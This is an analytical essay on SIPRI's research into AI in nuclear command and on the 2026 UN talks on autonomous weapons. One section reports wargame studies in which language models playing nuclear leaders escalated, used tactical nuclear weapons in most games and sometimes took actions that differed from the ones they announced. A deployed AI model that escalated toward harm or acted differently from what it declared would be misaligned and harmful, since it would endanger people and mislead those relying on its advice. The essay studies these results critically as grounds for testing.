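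In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated system that would guarantee retaliation even if a surprise attack left the president no time to act. They argued that automation would strengthen second-strike capability and that an enemy certain of retaliation would have less reason to attack.

These arguments are stronger for using AI to give advice than for letting it launch weapons automatically. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once an hour and gives a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks. At 8,760 checks a year, it will raise a false alarm about every 11 years. If a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, only about 1 per cent of alarms will be real, even if the system never misses an attack. These figures are invented, but whenever attacks are extremely rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms, so someone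 has to be able to doubt them.

Faster analysis gives the president more time to think only if governments don't use the minutes it saves to justify a quicker launch plan. Better monitoring also has a drawback, because a sensor that can count a rival's mobile missiles for a treaty can also help to target them. SIPRI's researchers accept part of the optimistic case. Su, Wan and colleagues see a role for AI in keeping stockpiles safe and detecting secret nuclear activities, neither of which puts pressure on anyone to launch.

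### Language models in simulated crises

Some of the evidence that AI advice could be dangerous comes from wargames played by language models. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found escalation in all five models they tested. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the experiment as showing that models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but models played every country, so the experiment could not compare them with people.

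Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could be different. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or backed down completely. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

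That last result is relevant to SIPRI's argument about time, because it suggests that a deadline can affect the advice as well as the person receiving it. But 21 games between three models are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models had only the information in the text, and their choices had no real consequences. They also acted as leaders, while a real decision-support system would advise one. The experiment is a good reason to test such advice before a government relies on it, but it provides no estimate of how often a real president would follow it.

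### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Governments have mostly responded to these dangers by promising to keep people in charge. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States promised to maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. A plan presented at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain used the same language. More than 60 countries, including Pakistan, endorsed the plan. China attended the summit but did not endorse the plan. Two months later, however, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of October 2025, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position.

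Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) explain in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the promise mainly addresses nuclear use that nobody intended. It does little to stop a leader who deliberately strikes first for fear of losing the country's missiles, and it may not stop a leader who trusts a faulty recommendation. In the illustration, Brava's president keeps full control of the launch decision but could still start a nuclear war.

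The promise is also vague about what counts as "informing" a decision. If that includes all software that shapes what a president believes, the promise covers much of ordinary intelligence work. If it includes only the last briefing, the promise leaves out most of the second route. In their October report, Su, Wan and colleagues warn that without definitions, accountability and technical standards, a commitment to human control may not be a meaningful safeguard. Some officials from countries without nuclear weapons also object, fearing that insisting on a human decision makes nuclear use sound acceptable as long as a person orders it.

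### What SIPRI proposes instead

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan propose rules at two levels. All nine nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems in which AI worries them most and agree on specific red lines for each. Countries could add national rules for conventional systems that affect nuclear forces, such as missile defences and underwater sensors. Rules tied to a system's function should last longer than limits on the size or type of a model, because new technology can quickly make such limits obsolete.

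Verification is the main obstacle. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking whether AI helps to guide them, and no government will open its nuclear command software to a rival. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan therefore favour steps that need less access, such as common testing standards among allies and, later, exchanges of test results. These would build habits of cooperation but could not reveal cheating.

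The October report offers more concrete goals. Su, Wan and colleagues suggest:

- an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, possibly extended to all platforms able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons;
- hotlines for incidents involving military AI, which they think could be especially useful for India and Pakistan;
- national declarations on how each country uses AI in its nuclear forces, perhaps with the backing of the UN Security Council;
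- rules of conduct for risky encounters, modelled on the 1972 Soviet–American agreement on incidents at sea.

The ban looks easiest to agree on because, as far as Su, Wan and colleagues know, nobody yet operates such a weapon. Extending it to dual-use platforms would close an obvious loophole, but it would also restrict conventional aircraft and drones that armed forces want to automate. Their third proposal, that states should make sure drones and loitering munitions do not target nuclear infrastructure, is harder still because it would mean giving up a military advantage in the middle of a war. Ukraine's strikes on Russian bombers suggest that a country under attack would be very unwilling to do that.

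### Talks between China and the United States

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a different form of one of these ideas. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had just held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November.

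Saalman and Su (2026), in *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI*, see the 2026 summits as a marked change from those under Biden. Foreign ministry and State Department officials dominated the earlier meetings, but trade officials and technology executives played a much larger part in 2026. They credit this new format with making more concrete AI measures possible. The format probably suits problems with commercial models better than nuclear ones, since trade officials do not run early-warning systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US–China channel as a way to warn of serious incidents involving either side's models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither country had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

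Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". By 28 November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is also unclear whether the technical dialogue due that month took place as a separate meeting.

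## SIPRI's part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

### Early advice to delegates

Unlike SIPRI's nuclear researchers, those who study autonomous weapons have a standing negotiation to advise, the CCW. They were writing for its delegates before the formal talks began. In 2016 Boulanin published an overview of the debate so far. The mapping study followed in November 2017, the month the GGE first met. In it, Boulanin and Verbruggen mainly advised delegates to discuss autonomy as a feature that many weapons have to some degree, instead of treating autonomous weapons as a separate class, and to stop concentrating on "full" autonomy.

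In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for national moratoriums on lethal robots, and CCW states responded by convening meetings of experts. Talk of full autonomy had made such weapons seem remote. The belief that they were weapons of the future influenced the states' response, according to Blanchard and Goussac (2025) in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. That belief is also convenient for governments, because they can condemn "fully autonomous" weapons without giving up anything they already have.

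### Testing the two-tier approach on imaginary weapons

By 2023 several groups of states had drafted rules that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagreed about what belonged in each tier, which was hard to discuss in the abstract because almost any limit depends on the weapon and where an army uses it. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) describes how SIPRI tried to get around this problem. In January 2024 the institute brought 22 experts to Stockholm and asked them to judge two fictional loitering munitions, the Alpha-100 for attacking tanks and the Beta-100 for attacking people. The experts first looked for features that would be unacceptable in any circumstances and would therefore belong in the prohibited tier. Then they discussed what conditions an army should have to meet before using the weapon.

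The Alpha-100 could search 20 square kilometres for two hours, and nobody could contact it after launch. Its target recognition was 85 per cent accurate in clear weather and open terrain. Most of the experts would tolerate its use against tanks if no civilians were nearby. The organisers then changed some of the details:

- When the targets became pick-up trucks used by an army, more than half of the experts wanted to rule out such attacks altogether, because a truck can stop being a lawful target after the launch.
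- When machine learning replaced hand-written rules, accuracy rose to 95 per cent. About half of the experts still considered machine learning unacceptable in itself, since users would be less able to anticipate what the weapon would do.
- When the weapon could go on learning after launch, nearly everyone wanted to prohibit it.

The Beta-100 divided the experts over whether autonomous weapons should ever attack people.

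Many of the experts also thought 85 per cent accuracy was too low for any use. This result is hard to interpret because a single percentage combines two kinds of error. A munition that fails to detect a tank and crashes in an empty field harms nobody, but one that misidentifies a tractor as a tank may kill a farmer. Some participants said they could accept a 15 per cent failure rate if a failed weapon simply hit the ground. A treaty that set a minimum accuracy would have to specify which kind of error it covered.

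Bruun found that the experts mostly judged sources of unpredictability in combination. They would often accept one, such as machine learning, but most objected when a second was added, such as civilians who might be in the area. Bruun suggests basing both tiers on "human agency", by which she means users' ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. States would prohibit weapons that make this impossible and restrict the others to conditions that preserve it.

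This gives negotiators a common test, but they could agree on it and still disagree about machine learning. Half of the experts thought machine learning made a weapon's behaviour impossible to anticipate, while the other half thought tight limits on time and area could compensate. Most of the participants were specialists in IHL, and Bruun notes that they often appealed to ethics without explaining what they meant. Their remarks did not commit their governments to anything, since the rules of the meeting prevented anyone from attributing remarks to them.

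### The 2025 report and the "false choice"

For the 2025 report, Blanchard and Goussac confidentially interviewed representatives of non-governmental organisations and of states from every UN regional group. They found that governments were weighing many more options than they discussed in public, where the only choice seemed to be whether to negotiate a binding treaty. They did not recommend a single option, but they advised any state that wanted an instrument, binding or not, to build on the GGE's "rolling text", a draft that the group's Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. They also asked states to consider the risks that autonomous weapons share with other uses of AI in decisions to use force.

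In his "false choice" article, Blanchard calls the public version of the debate "ban or bust". He explains that some governments want wholesale change because they fear a modest agreement would prevent a stronger one. Others think political declarations and guidance on existing law can influence behaviour now and help prepare for a treaty. Blanchard sympathises with the second group, writing that "something might be better than nothing", but acknowledges that more openness could reveal either hidden agreement or further obstacles.

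Japan's position illustrates the variety he describes. In 2024 the Japanese government said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part in making them.

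### How much influence has SIPRI had?

SIPRI has access to the talks. Three of its researchers attended the GGE session of September 2025, and the next month SIPRI launched the new report at a UN event in New York that it held with the Netherlands and Switzerland. It is much harder to establish whether this access has changed anything.

States largely followed the advice to build on the rolling text, but many had reached the same conclusion independently. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that Brazil spoke at that September session for 42 countries that already considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. SIPRI's report appeared the same month, so it is unlikely to have persuaded them. The Netherlands, one of three governments that paid for the report, also chaired the group that wrote the text. One of the report's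 sponsors therefore had an interest in its advice, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

The 2020 report on human control is the SIPRI work most likely to have influenced the talks. The ICRC cites it, but an ICRC specialist co-wrote it, so the citation does not show that SIPRI persuaded an outside organisation. The report's three kinds of control also recur in later UN discussion. In September 2026 the GGE agreed on a set of "elements" for an instrument. Under these, states are to limit a weapon's targets, the duration and area of its use, and the scale of the operation, and to make sure people can deactivate it where feasible. This is close to SIPRI's list, but the ICRC was developing similar limits and included them in its 2021 position, and several states were writing similar proposals. The resemblance could come from SIPRI, from the ICRC, or from the fact that time and place are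 obvious things to limit. A negotiator's account of where a particular paragraph came from would be better evidence.

The 2017 advice had mixed results. Stop Killer Robots lists SIPRI's mapping study among its resources, a small but documented sign of uptake. But the UN still discusses "lethal autonomous weapons systems" as a category, which Boulanin and Verbruggen advised against. The 2026 elements avoid making "full" autonomy the test. They describe weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and exclude cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. This definition fits SIPRI's advice, but it also resembles the one the United States has used since 2012.

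States had also included the two-tier approach in their drafts before Bruun wrote about it. SIPRI's distinct contribution there was a method for finding out where people disagree, although other organisations had already run scenario exercises on autonomous weapons.

### What states and campaigners want

A majority of CCW states want a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour by the middle of the review conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A larger number, 163, voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October 2026 to urge CCW states to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China was among nine that abstained. The 163 votes were not all for a treaty, since a state can want negotiations but prefer a non-binding result.

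Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and regulates the rest. Similarly, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to use the review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol that would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people.

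The United States argues that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. In a paper for the conference, it proposed a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology and military practice changed. Russia has long maintained that existing IHL is sufficient and that the CCW is the right place to discuss the subject.

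The first disagreement is therefore about whether existing law is enough. The ICRC complains that the 2026 elements mostly confirm general principles of IHL. It says a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text. SIPRI's finding that governments read the same rules differently supports the view that existing law has a gap, but a shared interpretation could fill it without a treaty if states followed it.

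Whether states would follow rules on autonomous weapons depends partly on whether the rules are legally binding. A new government can drop a political commitment immediately, while leaving a treaty takes a formal and public decision. But a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited a weapon before anyone had used it in war. A protocol on autonomous weapons would not bind the United States and Russia, two major military powers, if they refused to join. It could still affect them indirectly, for instance if allies that had joined refused to operate prohibited weapons alongside American forces.

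States still have to decide whether to keep negotiating in the CCW, where one state can block any agreement. Groups of states have gone outside it before, to negotiate the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, has become a second forum for discussion. In SIPRI's 2026 Yearbook, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes how discussions expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025. Leaving the CCW would probably produce a stronger text sooner. Staying keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, which is worth a good deal, but only if they eventually agree to something.

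SIPRI avoided choosing between these positions in its 2020 report and again in 2025. This makes the research acceptable to delegations that disagree with one another, but less useful to a government that has to decide when to give up on consensus.

### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). It expired in 2026, so the review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what would follow the mandate.

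Delegates arrived with very different timetables. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed taking until 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed a much slower process.

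| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the opening day of the conference. Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

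Schialer's plan had the support of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority then made concessions to win over Russia and the United States. By Thursday evening someone had proposed an alternative to almost every important word. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Later versions mentioned an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three the text no longer contained either.

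The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the official final document, the GGE must set out which principles and requirements of IHL apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. It must also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, the GGE must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The next session begins on 1 March 2027.

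The word "elaborate" may matter less than the night's argument over it suggests, because governments drafting a text by consensus are negotiating it whatever they call the process. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because those words summarized the two-tier approach. The new mandate doesn't rule that approach out, but a state that opposes the approach can now point out that nobody agreed to it.

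The foreign ministry of Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). This view has some basis, since the GGE has moved from collecting elements of an instrument to writing it. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity, though it considered the overwhelming support for negotiations a strong signal. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called the result "an empty agreement". Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

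The critics have the better argument about what to expect by 2028. The GGE must adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a protocol just as they could block negotiations this time. The group's record also supports the critics. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree" before the group's last session in 2026, and the elements the group adopted were still weaker than many states wanted. The Swiss view would be stronger if the United States came to accept the substance of the rules while still refusing to make them binding, because other states could later turn that text into a treaty.

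Blanchard was right that there are many possibilities between a ban and nothing, and the conference's result was one of them. But the delegates in Geneva considered intermediate options, including mixtures of binding and non-binding rules, and Russia reportedly would not accept the word "negotiate" in any of them. More openness and nuance would not have removed that obstacle. Blanchard also wrote that states would "vote" on the next step at the end of 2026. If they had, Schialer's plan would probably have passed.

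Separate UN dialogues on military AI will take place in 2027 and 2028. States could use them to follow SIPRI's 2025 recommendation and discuss autonomous weapons together with other military uses of AI, such as software that recommends targets. A government that dislikes the CCW process could also use them as a reason to postpone decisions there.

### Procurement and the role of companies

SIPRI's newest work for the talks is a report on military AI procurement, which it published in February 2026 and presented at the GGE's session in March. Procurement is a practical subject for a deadlocked forum because a government can change its own contracts without other governments' consent. A defence ministry that wants to be able to investigate unlawful strikes can refuse to buy munitions that don't record what their sensors detected. It can also demand test results that show how often the software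 mistakes a tractor for a tank. These conditions are much easier to impose before the ministry signs the contract than after it has bought several thousand munitions. But they bind only the suppliers of governments that choose to impose them, and a ministry at war may care more about fast delivery.

A ministry that wants to set such conditions also needs to know what is technically possible, and the companies selling the weapon usually know the most about that. SIPRI took up this problem in November 2026 with a report and an essay on companies' influence over military AI policy. Blanchard and Bruun's warning about regulatory capture applies to the GGE's next two years. For example, the 2026 elements require people to be able to deactivate a weapon "where feasible", and someone will have to tell the delegates what is feasible. Manufacturers have the expertise, but also a commercial reason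 to say that a tighter rule can't be met. Governments with their own engineers can check the answer, but many states in the talks have no such engineers and would have to rely on other governments, campaigners or institutes like SIPRI.
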